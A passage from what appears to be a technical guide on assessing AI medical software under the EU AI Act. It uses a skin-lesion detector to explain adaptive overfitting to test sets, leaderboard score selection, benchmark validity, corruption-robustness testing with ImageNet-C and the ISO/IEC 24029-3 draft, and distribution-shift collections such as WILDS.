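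Developers rarely work from a fixed list of candidates, however. They look at the scores, combine whatever seemed to help and try again, which can inflate the score far more than choosing the best candidate does. Suppose a test has 200 cases, each with two possible answers. A developer submits 100 sets of coin-toss answers, reverses every set that scores below half, and combines all 100 by majority vote. The combined answers will be right on about 71% of the test cases, but the same method would be right on only about half of new cases. The best single set would have scored about 59% on the test.

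In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried an attack of this kind on the scoring method of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The public scores quickly became unreliable as submissions accumulated. In the worst case, the error in these scores grows with the square root of the number of submissions, whereas for models chosen in advance it grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

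### Protecting the test set

The simplest protection is for the provider to make all its choices using validation data, keep the test set sealed until one version is finished, and then test that version once. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% then has a 1.7% chance of passing, however many candidates the provider tried beforehand.

Software that really detects 95% of melanomas fails the test three times in ten, and the provider will then want to try again. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to bound the risk of a misleading result when a test set is reused. If everything the developers have learned from the test set fits into *k* bits, they could have received at most 2^*k* different messages, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2^*k* times the chance in a single test.

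The provider can improve on this limit if it learns only "pass" or "fail" and stops at the first pass. Every new attempt then follows an unbroken run of failures. Five attempts together have at most a 12.5% chance of a false pass (five times 2.5%), whatever the developers change in between. To keep the total at 2.5%, the provider could plan for five attempts from the start and allow nine misses in each. The calculation no longer holds if an engineer looks at the missed photographs, because they contain much more information than a pass or fail result.

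Dwork and colleagues' main proposal is a reusable holdout, which lets developers ask many questions without seeing the test data. They send each question, such as how accurate a model is, to a program called Thresholdout, which compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the test data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. If they are far apart, it returns a value with random noise added and deducts the question from a fixed budget. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any answer can depend on a single record. Developers can ask an enormous number of questions as long as they rarely overfit. A neural network that has nearly memorised its training photographs would exhaust the budget quickly, so the lesion provider would do better to use validation data instead of training data for the comparison.

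Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is a method for reporting scores on leaderboards, the public rankings of competitions and benchmarks. It shows a new score, rounded, only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of two percentage points, a first model that scores 90.5% might appear as 90%. A second model's 91.5% would also appear as 90%, and a third's 93.5% as 94%. Developers can't exploit small lucky differences because they never see them. On real submissions to one Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

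The Ladder is less useful for a small medical test. By Blum and Hardt's formula, a provider making 20 submissions would need more than 200,000 melanomas to guarantee that the displayed score is within five points of the true one. This is the worst case, and ordinary developers would distort the score less. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the sample is small.

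The protection also weakens when developers see several results at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four multi-task benchmarks for language models. Their attacker combined existing models at random and used the published scores to build a final entry. When the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record, the final entry ranked first on the reused data but not on fresh data in 49% of trials. When the attacker saw the task scores of every entry that no earlier entry had beaten, this happened in 95% of trials. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, a provider that receives sensitivity, specificity and results for ten patient groups after every trial learns much more than one told only that its system failed.

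The provider can avoid the problem altogether by testing each release on patients whose data it has never used, then adding their data to the validation or training set. This gives the clearest result, but the lesion provider would need another 200 melanomas for every release.

A third party can also hold the test data. Kaggle asks competitors to submit answers for a whole test set without telling them which cases count towards the public score and which towards the final ranking. In its face recognition evaluations, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs developers' compiled software on images the developers do not receive. Having a third party hold the data keeps the cases out of training, but developers can still adaptively overfit if they can submit as often as they like and get detailed scores each time. The third party therefore has to limit both the number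 of submissions and the detail of the scores.

### How large the effect is in practice

The theory covers what a determined attacker could do, but two studies from 2019 measured overfitting in ordinary research and both found less than many people had feared.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for almost a decade. They took new pictures from the original sources, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and followed the original labelling instructions. Existing models scored lower on the new test sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The accuracy of the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

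A drop like this can have three causes: adaptive overfitting, a difference between the old and new pictures, and chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. The newer models followed more years of tuning on the same test set, so overfitting should have made their scores fall further. Their scores fell less, because each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, but their experiment cannot rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

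Small choices about which pictures to include mattered a great deal. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of the ImageNet test set using paid workers' votes on which candidate photographs showed a given object. All three contained correctly labelled pictures from the same pool.

| Photographs in the new test set | Share of workers who selected them, on average | Average change in accuracy |
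|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test set's votes | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Those with the most votes | 93% | +2.1 points |

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later showed that the matching was biased. A few workers' votes are a noisy measure of how clear a photograph is, so photographs with equal votes were not equally clear. After Engstrom and colleagues collected more votes and corrected the bias, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they had started from remained unexplained. This matters for the lesion provider because quietly removing unclear photographs from its test set could raise the score by more than years of reusing the set would.

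Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because most of them randomly split one test set into public and private parts. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Competitors could tune their models to the public score but did not see the private score until the end. The two scores matched closely. Among the top tenth of submissions, gaps were more common than chance would explain, but usually below one percentage point of accuracy. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

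The small effect has several explanations. Researchers mostly react to clear improvements, which limits what they learn from the test set in much the same way as the Ladder does. Their models also tend to make the same errors, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that this overlap keeps a test set usable for longer, as in the example with ρ = 0.8. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) takes a third explanation from earlier work, that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. The lesion software benefits little from this because it has only two possible answers, compared with a thousand for ImageNet.

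The exceptions in the Kaggle study are more relevant to medical software. Roelofs and colleagues found that most competitions with large gaps had very small test sets or had not divided them at random. One had 90 public test cases, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The lesion test, with 200 melanomas, looks more like these than like the popular competitions, which had thousands of cases or more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites similar evidence that scores were often lower on the test set than in validation, especially when data sets had about 1,000 observations or fewer.

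In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to measure the effect of tuning on the test set. In each run, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the starting values of the network. They then compared the combination that did best on validation data with the one that did best on the test data. On CIFAR-10, these were the same combination about half the time. Choosing on the test set inflated scores on all five tasks, but usually by less than the normal variation between runs, and the ranking of models barely changed. They encourage other researchers to report such tuning openly.

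Their advice does not suit a conformity assessment, though it may suit research that compares methods. A confidence interval allows for random variation, which can go either way, but not for a bias that always favours the provider. Suppose tuning raised the lesion software's score by half a standard deviation, or about one percentage point. A model with a true sensitivity of 90% would then pass the 11-miss rule about 6% of the time, instead of 1.7%. Knowing how the candidates rank would not help, because the provider has to declare a performance level.

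### Picking the best score for a leaderboard

How researchers use test sets is a poor guide to what companies do when a high score is worth money. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released its Llama 4 models.

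This works like the twenty-model example, except that the models are scored on votes instead of melanomas. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance explains the difference. But a company that withdrew the lower score would have gained four places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

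The size of the advantage is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. Neither point affects the basic argument, because the best of several noisy scores is too high on average.

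Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has since said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". By his account, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the team used different models for different benchmarks. *GardenBench* (2026) describes selective publication by model providers as common. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence of it. The paper estimated models' capabilities separately on benchmarks that leading companies report and on other benchmarks. If companies had tuned their models to the reported benchmarks, or published only flattering results, the estimates from those benchmarks should be higher. This comparison can miss a modest effect and can't detect one that raises both estimates equally.

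Singh and colleagues want leaderboards to publish every result permanently, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a company can test at once. A notified body could similarly ask for a list of every run on the test set, with the date, version and result, including runs of versions the provider abandoned. Without that list, an assessor can't tell whether 190 out of 200 was the first result or the best of twenty.

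### The dispute over fixed certification test sets

Nessler and colleagues call it a fallacy that an authority could assemble one good test set and use it for every product of a given kind. They trace this idea to research benchmarks, where a fixed dataset lets scientists compare methods under equal conditions. A certificate, by contrast, has to establish whether one particular model works in the real world. They argue that once a fixed test set determines which products may be sold, nobody could rule out that information about it had reached the training process, so the results would no longer be valid.

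One argument for a shared test set is that it makes products easier to compare. If two lesion products each detect 95% of the melanomas in separate sets of 200, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.3 percentage points. If both are tested on the same 200 melanomas and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 3 points. Another argument is that a shared set requires less data. If melanomas appear in 1% of visits, ten providers would need about 200,000 visits in total to find 200 melanomas each, while a shared set would need about 20,000.

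The risk of leaks also depends on who holds the data. If a testing body runs the software itself and reveals only whether it passed, a provider learns very little from one attempt. The body could also rotate the cases. If it kept a pool of 2,000 melanomas and drew 200 at random for each assessment, two assessments would share about 20 on average, so knowing the cases in one would help little with the next. It could also replace part of the pool every year, which would keep the photographs up to date with new cameras.

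Nessler and colleagues' argument is convincing against a published test set. Its strength against a sealed and rotating set depends on how far people trust the custodian. A more serious problem is that products are used in different conditions. A shared set of hospital photographs would not represent the lesion provider's family practices, however well the testing body guarded it. Shared sets work best where the inputs are standardised. The EU's rules for HIV tests offer a compromise, since they fix the number and types of specimens but let manufacturers obtain their own.

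The AI Act does not settle the dispute, because Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks, and a benchmark could be either a fixed set of cases or a shared method for collecting them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) cites further provisions that involve regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials of new systems), the European AI Board and the Act's scientific panel in developing benchmarks.

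### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Eriksson and colleagues work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, although the paper gives their personal views. They reviewed about 100 studies from 2014 to 2024 that criticise AI benchmarks, and grouped the criticisms under nine headings, from poor documentation to gaming. Overfitting is only part of the problem, because even a new, unused benchmark can measure the wrong thing.

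Researchers call this a lack of construct validity. One model in the review appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays, but had learned to recognise the chest drains used to treat them. In another study, researchers compared medical benchmarks with the tasks clinicians said they wanted AI to do. Most of the benchmarks did not meet those needs, and the most urgently requested tasks had no benchmarks. A high score can therefore be accurate but provide little evidence that a product is suitable for its intended purpose.

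Many benchmarks are also hard to check. A study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with scripts for replicating the results, and no more than ten repeated their evaluations or reported statistical significance. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), designers may, intentionally or not, choose examples that favour particular kinds of model. Eriksson and colleagues write that how often a benchmark is cited does not indicate its quality, because some benchmarks become standard merely by appearing alongside a popular model.

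They conclude that benchmarks are currently unsuited to being policymakers' main source of assurance, and call for standard methods of judging whether a benchmark can be trusted. Their review included only studies mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, so it can't show how common each shortcoming is. The conclusion still holds for the lesion provider. It could use HAM10000, the public archive of skin images, to compare candidate models early in development. But the archive's images were not sampled from the practices where the software will be used, so even a perfect score would not support the sensitivity stated in the instructions for use.

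## Testing on corrupted inputs

Even a fresh, well-guarded test set contains few bad photographs. Suppose 5% of the pictures taken in family practices are noticeably blurred. Only about ten of the lesion provider's 200 test melanoma pictures would be blurred, and each melanoma the software missed among them would lower its measured sensitivity on blurred pictures by ten percentage points. If the provider blurs all 200 pictures by computer, it can measure the effect of blur on the whole set without recruiting more patients.

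Such a test is cheap and isolates the effect of the blur, because the lesions and their diagnoses stay the same. The provider can also increase the blur step by step to find where the software stops being safe.

A corrupted copy of a test photograph still shows a test patient, so engineers should experiment on corrupted validation photographs and run the corrupted test only once, together with the clean test.

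### Choosing corruptions from the risk analysis

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that calling a system robust means little until the provider has specified which aspect of performance has to stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes in the input the system has to withstand ("robustness to what").

Which performance metric matters most depends on which errors do the most harm. A filter that selects videos for children should let very few harmful ones through, even if it also blocks many harmless ones. A shop's theft detector may raise false alerts as long as it catches most thieves. For the lesion software, sensitivity matters most, so the provider might set a strict limit on how far blur may reduce sensitivity and a looser limit for specificity.

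The answer to "to what" can come from the risk analysis, because Article 9 already requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks. Tamponi and colleagues narrow the list further by considering the use case, the data and the type of model. The lesion provider might arrive at this list:

| What goes wrong in the practice | Corruption | How to find a realistic range |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's hand moves | Motion blur | Measure the blur in 500 photographs from real visits |
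| The clip-on lens sits slightly off the skin | Defocus blur | Photograph a test chart at several distances |
| The room is dim | Noise and lower brightness | Record light levels in ten practices |
| The practice's software shrinks the file | JPEG compression and resizing | Ask the software's suppliers for their settings |
| Hairs cross the lesion | Dark lines drawn over the image | Count hairs in existing photographs |

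Similar products can need quite different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer network against deliberate manipulation of the images, which the Act treats as a cybersecurity issue. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis network on chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones.

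Tamponi and colleagues want European standards to list the relevant perturbations for each field, because general standards leave providers too much room for arbitrary choices. Until such lists exist, a provider that tests few corruptions will pass more easily than a more careful competitor. An assessor can counter this by checking that every risk in the risk file that involves a degraded input has either a test or a reason for not having one.

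AESIA's guide to robustness sets out six steps: choose objectives and metrics, plan the experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them and decide. If the system isn't robust enough, the provider repeats the process until it reaches its goal, and may change the objectives, metrics or experiments each time. This is reasonable during development, but in the final test it would let the provider change the test until the system passed. Article 9 requires metrics and thresholds to be defined beforehand.

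### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), describes a more detailed procedure for neural networks, but ISO and StandICT.eu still list it as a draft. ISO's listing shows that voting has closed, a stage that the Serbian standards institute ISS dates to 28 April 2026. Even the final version would not give a presumption of conformity on its own.

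The provider has to document whether it is testing inside or outside the intended "domain", the draft's term for the conditions of use. If a system is meant to recognise the German spoken in Germany, its domain includes background voices, cheap microphones and damaged audio files, but not Austrian German. A test on Austrian speakers shows users what to expect if they use the product with Austrian German, but it doesn't mean that the product is intended for that use.

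For the lesion software, a slightly shaky photograph is inside the domain, and one taken without the clip-on lens is outside. If the software fails on shaky photographs, it fails in its intended use, so the provider has to improve it or make it reject them. If it fails on photographs taken without the lens, a warning and an automatic check for the lens may be enough.

The draft is inconsistent about whether degraded inputs are inside the domain. An earlier clause puts microphone noise inside it, but the rule for performance drops compares "in-domain" with "out-of-domain" data, as if every degraded input were outside. The provider can avoid the confusion by describing the two conditions it compares, such as "sharp" and "blurred at severity 3".

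**Paired and set-level data.** In paired data, every normal case has a degraded version that differs only in the feature under test. In set-level data, the normal and degraded cases are separate collections. They may differ in size and source, but the feature under test must be the main difference between them.

Testing the same images with and without corruption measures the performance drop more precisely than testing separate sets of images. Suppose the software detects 190 of 200 melanomas in clean photographs and 182 in blurred copies, where it misses ten it had detected and detects two it had missed. The drop is four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 7.4. If the same two rates came from separate sets of 200 melanomas, the interval would run from about −1 to 9, and the provider could not be sure that blur reduced detection.

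**Thresholds.** The provider must set the largest acceptable drop before the assessment, based on the task, the context and good practice. The system counts as robust if the measured drop is below this limit. The draft gives no numbers, and its rule does not account for chance. With a limit of five points, the lesion software would pass because its measured drop is four, although the true drop could be seven. To show that the true drop is below five, the provider would need to test more than 2,200 melanomas, assuming the same pattern of results.

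A test that limits the drop in sensitivity also needs a minimum score, like the one in Paul and Nandy's formula. Otherwise, software that detects only 70% of melanomas in clean photographs and 69% in blurred ones could pass, because its sensitivity drops by just one point. The lesion software detected 91% of melanomas in blurred photographs, but it missed 18 and the pass rule allows 11, so the provider can't claim 90% sensitivity on blurred photographs.

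The provider can also degrade the input and count how often the output changes. In the example, 12 of the 200 outputs changed, a failure rate of 6%, although sensitivity fell by only four points. This test needs no diagnoses, so the provider can run it on thousands of ordinary photographs from practices. It can't replace measuring performance, because software passes if it gives the same wrong answer before and after the input is degraded.

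**Combinations.** The draft requires the provider to test each perturbation separately where possible, as well as "meaningful combinations". Six corruptions at five severities make 30 single tests, 375 pairs and 2,500 sets of three. The provider can shorten this list by considering which corruptions are physically likely to occur together. In a dim room, for example, a phone keeps its shutter open longer and amplifies the signal, so motion blur and noise tend to occur together, and the provider should test that pair first. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes an automated search for harmful combinations within a fixed testing budget, and notes that the usual benchmarks apply corruptions one at a time.

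**Rejected inputs.** A system can also be robust by detecting a bad input and handing the case to a person, and the draft allows the provider to test this ability directly. Suppose that at the highest severity of blur, the lesion software rejects 150 of the 200 melanoma photographs, detects 35 melanomas and misses 15. Its sensitivity on the 50 photographs it assesses is 70%, but if the nurse retakes each rejected photograph, the blurred photographs lead to only 15 wrongly cleared melanomas. The provider should therefore report detected, missed and rejected cases at each severity. These counts also supply some of the evidence on system behaviour that Article 15(4) calls for.

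### ImageNet-C and its two scores

Many corruption tests for images follow the design of ImageNet-C. To build it, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took ImageNet's validation photographs and degraded them by computer in 15 ways:

| Category | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
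| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The benchmark applies each of its 15 corruptions at five severities, giving 75 degraded versions of every photograph. The corruptions vary randomly where possible, so no two photographs have the same fog. The benchmark also includes four extra corruptions for experiments, so some later papers count 19. Developers may train on other distortions, but are not supposed to train on the 15 in the test.

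To summarise the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a system with a reference model. They used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Let *E*(*s*, *c*) be the share of photographs the system gets wrong under corruption *c* at severity *s*. The corruption error is the system's total error across the five severities divided by the reference model's:

CE(*c*) = Σ *E*(*s*, *c*) / Σ *E*_ref(*s*, *c*)

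The relative corruption error first subtracts each model's error on clean photographs, so it compares how much the two models deteriorate:

Relative CE(*c*) = Σ [*E*(*s*, *c*) − *E*_clean] / Σ [*E*_ref(*s*, *c*) − *E*_ref,clean]

Averaging either score over all 15 corruptions gives a single figure for the system. Dividing by the reference model's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating that average.

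Suppose the lesion provider blurs its 2,000 test photographs at five severities and uses an older product as the reference.

| Blur | Lesion software, errors | Increase over clean | Reference model, errors | Increase over clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | | 25% | |
| Severity 1 | 18% | 4 points | 28% | 3 points |
| Severity 2 | 24% | 10 points | 33% | 8 points |
| Severity 3 | 32% | 18 points | 39% | 14 points |
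| Severity 4 | 39% | 25 points | 46% | 21 points |
| Severity 5 | 47% | 33 points | 54% | 29 points |
| Total, severities 1 to 5 | 160 | 90 | 200 | 75 |

The corruption error is 160/200 = 80%, and the relative corruption error is 90/75 = 120%. The lesion software makes fewer mistakes than the older product at every severity, but corruption raises its error rate more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in research models. ResNet-50 misclassified 24% of clean photographs, compared with 44% for the older AlexNet, and its mean corruption error was 77%. But the relative scores suggested that robustness itself had declined slightly from AlexNet to the ResNet models.

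A clinic choosing between the two lesion products should prefer the new one, because it makes fewer errors on both sharp and blurred photographs. The relative score matters because it shows how far accuracy falls below the figure in the instructions when photographs are blurred. That shortfall is larger for the new product, whose instructions state "accuracy 86%", than for the older one.

Neither score is suitable as an acceptance threshold on its own. Both depend on the reference model, so a provider could improve its scores by choosing a weaker one. They also average over severities. The lesion software's accuracy drops by 18 points on average, but by 33 at the highest severity.

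Both scores also have the same weakness as plain accuracy. If blur made the software clear every patient, it would miss all 200 melanomas but make no other errors, and its corruption error would still be an excellent 25%. The provider should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately at each severity.

The average also does not predict performance in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their score gives all five severities equal weight. Suppose 80% of photographs from family practices are sharp, 12% have blur of severity 1, 5% have severity 2, 2% have severity 3 and 1% have severity 4. On the test set's mix of lesions, the expected error rate would be 15.6%, much closer to the clean result than to the average of 32% under blur.

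### How severe is "severe"?

The five severity levels have no natural unit, so the provider has to show what they correspond to in a clinic. It also has to check that the corrupted images still show enough to identify the right answer. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C to study how image models represent concepts, leaves out severity 5 because the degradation often obscures the object. The lesion provider could show a sample of blurred photographs to dermatologists. If they can no longer recognise melanomas at severity 5, the software should reject such photographs, and testing its diagnoses at that level would serve little purpose.

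How bad a corrupted image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it lowers a model's accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and levels of corruption. On a benchmark of visual questions, a severe reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine of the models, while mild frosted-glass blur, which is much less noticeable, lowered it by 8.1 points. A provider that tested only the corruptions that look worst could therefore miss those that reduce accuracy most.

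Enlarging the image or distorting its shape caused the largest drops, of up to 34 points. Turning the image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 graded corruptions at their highest level. These changes can happen even when the original photograph is good, for instance when an app resizes a picture or ignores the phone's orientation.

Saxena and colleagues report a model's largest drop in accuracy and the share of settings in which it loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B lost about 3.5 points on average across the 133 settings, but it lost 30.5 points in the worst setting and more than a tenth of its clean accuracy in 13 of them. These measures suit a conformity assessment better than an average because they direct attention to the few conditions that need a remedy.

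### Text, speech, sensors and records

The same approach works for other kinds of data, but what makes a test unrealistic differs for each kind. Several of the corruptions below are examples from the ISO draft.

| Data | Possible corruptions | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Typing errors, changed words, added web addresses | Changing the meaning, so that the label is no longer right |
| Speech | Background voices, street noise, a poor microphone | Adding noise to calm studio speech, although people raise their voices in noisy places |
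| Heart recordings (ECG) | Hum from power lines, a loose electrode | Adding the noise after the filter that would normally remove it |
| Other sensors | Gradual wear, drift, lost signals | Assuming that sensors fail one at a time |
| Tables of records | Missing fields, wrong units, typing errors | Deleting values at random when real gaps occur together |

For text, AESIA's guide gives the example of a system that classifies complaints as true or false. The risk is that a few keywords decide the result, and the worst error is to label a true complaint false, because nobody would then deal with it properly. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false complaints, copies them, and randomly changes 5% of the words in the copies using a broad list of Spanish words. It then examines how this affects the system's output.

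The guide doesn't specify how many copies to make or how many changed outputs are acceptable. The number of copies matters because random changes rarely remove a particular keyword. When the provider changes ten words in a 200-word complaint, the keyword disappears from only 5% of the copies, so the provider would need 59 copies of each complaint for a 95% chance that at least one lacks it. Random changes are even less likely to add a particular keyword. If the list has 10,000 words, a given word will be added to about one copy in a thousand.

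It would be more efficient for the provider to test directly, by inserting or removing the words it suspects and checking whether the result changes. The ISO draft takes examples of such tests from a method called CheckList. A tester can swap neighbouring letters or add a random web address to a text and check that the output stays the same. A tester can also add a positive phrase to a review and check that the system's confidence that the review is positive stays the same or rises.

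Random word changes can also make the label wrong. If the program replaces "not" in "he did not return the money", the complaint describes a different event. Somebody therefore has to read a sample of the altered texts and check that the original labels still apply.

For tabular data, AESIA's guide describes a system that ranks employees for promotion. Some employees have incomplete records and might rank lower for that reason alone. The guide suggests alerting staff to anyone with less information than average, and producing a second ranking in which estimates fill the gaps. To test these measures, a provider can delete fields from complete records and see how far each employee moves in the ranking. It should delete fields that would go missing together in practice. If the connection to the staff training database failed, for instance, every course an employee had taken would disappear at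 once.

### What the scores predict

A provider might hope that software which copes well with blur and noise will also cope with a new country or hospital. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested this idea on 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. More accurate models usually do better on new data too, so they separated robustness from accuracy:

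effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted data − accuracy expected there from the model's clean accuracy

The expected value comes from a line fitted through the results of ordinary models. A model above the line does better on the shifted data than expected from its clean accuracy.

Taori and colleagues found that effective robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a test set collected by Recht and colleagues. Some single corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average, but none was reliable across all the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data was the main thing that helped with several natural shifts, but it didn't always work.

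The models in this study are now old, but the result isn't surprising. ImageNetV2 has no added blur or noise, so robustness to either should do little to improve a model's accuracy on it. For the lesion provider, a good result on blurred photographs is evidence that the system handles blur, but very little evidence of how well it works for patients in Poland.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that robustness to one corruption may not carry over to another. Developers often train on altered copies of their images, which is called data augmentation. Mintun and colleagues trained small networks with 512 different sets of alterations and measured how closely the alterations resembled each test corruption. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, networks trained on more similar alterations made clearly fewer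 errors. Even when developers exclude a test corruption from training, they may still include alterations that resemble it. For example, overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks much like motion blur.

They then built a second test from ten corruptions that looked unlike those in ImageNet-C but were equally hard for an ordinary model.

| Training method | Errors on ImageNet-C | Errors on the dissimilar corruptions |
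|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| Patch Gaussian, which adds patches of noise | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix, a broad mix of alterations | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 to 1.1 points. The broader method kept more than half its advantage, so some robustness carried over. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some types of corruption for the final test, just as developers hold back some images.

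This advice needs adapting for a product. The lesion provider knows that nurses will take blurred photographs, so it should train on blur. A test on new patients with the same kind of blur then fairly measures performance on blurred photographs, but it isn't evidence about corruptions the provider didn't foresee. To get that evidence, the provider needs to test on at least one type of corruption unlike any in training.

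It is hard to find corruptions that are absent from the training data of models trained on billions of web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) shows that LAION, a huge collection of web images, already contains noise, blur, fog and compression much like those in ImageNet-C. Models trained on LAION get high scores on ImageNet-C, but this may only be because their training data included similar corruptions. The paper therefore introduces six artificial distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny tiles of other pictures or covering it with geometric shapes. Scores differed far more between models on these distortions than on ImageNet-C.

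They also checked that it was possible to pass their test. Training one model on the distortions raised its accuracy on the tiled pictures from 45% to 81%, so the pictures still contained enough information. In a laboratory experiment with 19 people, the best models matched or outperformed the best human participants on most of the distortions.

For the lesion provider, it doesn't matter if the base model was trained on blurred pictures, as long as it wasn't trained on pictures of the test patients. If that training helps the software with blurred photographs, patients benefit. Realistic corruptions therefore remain the right test for the hazards in the risk file. Nurses won't submit photographs with the distortions in LAION-C, such as images made of tiles, but these distortions are useful for testing how a system copes with something entirely new.

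The older corruptions haven't become easy for every model either. Researchers still use ImageNet-C, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) does alongside Mintun and colleagues' set. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined six large models from OpenAI and Meta that turn pictures into lists of numbers for other software to use. Ordinary changes such as compression, brightness and contrast altered these numbers enough that Liu and colleagues call the models generally non-robust. How much the numbers changed helped predict how much the performance of a system built on the model would drop. A provider that starts from such a model can therefore compare several candidates before training anything.

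A more accurate base model isn't necessarily more robust. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark of 14 corruptions on which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

The lesion provider can also check whether its simulated blur behaves like real blur. At each of 500 visits, a nurse could take two careful photographs and one hurried one. The provider would count how often the software's answer differs between the two careful photographs, and between a careful one and the hurried one. It would then digitally blur the careful photographs to match the hurried ones and count again. The check requires no diagnoses, so any patient with a pigmented lesion can take part. If the answer changes in 11% of the real pairs but only 6% of the simulated ones, the simulation is too mild, and the provider should correct it before relying on the results for its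 200 melanomas.

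## Testing on data from other places, periods and populations

Software that performs well on images with simulated blur may still fail in a country that supplied none of its training data, so the lesion provider needs to test it on real photographs from such places. Researchers have assembled public collections for this kind of test. Their results show how far performance can fall and how much the measured drop depends on how it is calculated.

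### The WILDS collection

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets with naturally occurring distribution shifts. Working with experts in each field, they required that the shift be realistic, that standard models do much worse after it, and that the training data come from several sources, so that a model could learn what varies between them.

Each case in WILDS is labelled with its source, such as a hospital or a camera. In some of the data sets, the official split assigns whole sources to either training or testing, so the model is tested only on new sources. In others, such as the online comments in CivilComments, the training and test data contain the same groups, and the score is the model's result on its worst group. WILDS usually also provides a held-out set from the training sources, which gives the ordinary result for comparison. Developers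 choose their settings on a further set of unseen sources, so the test sources don't influence those choices.

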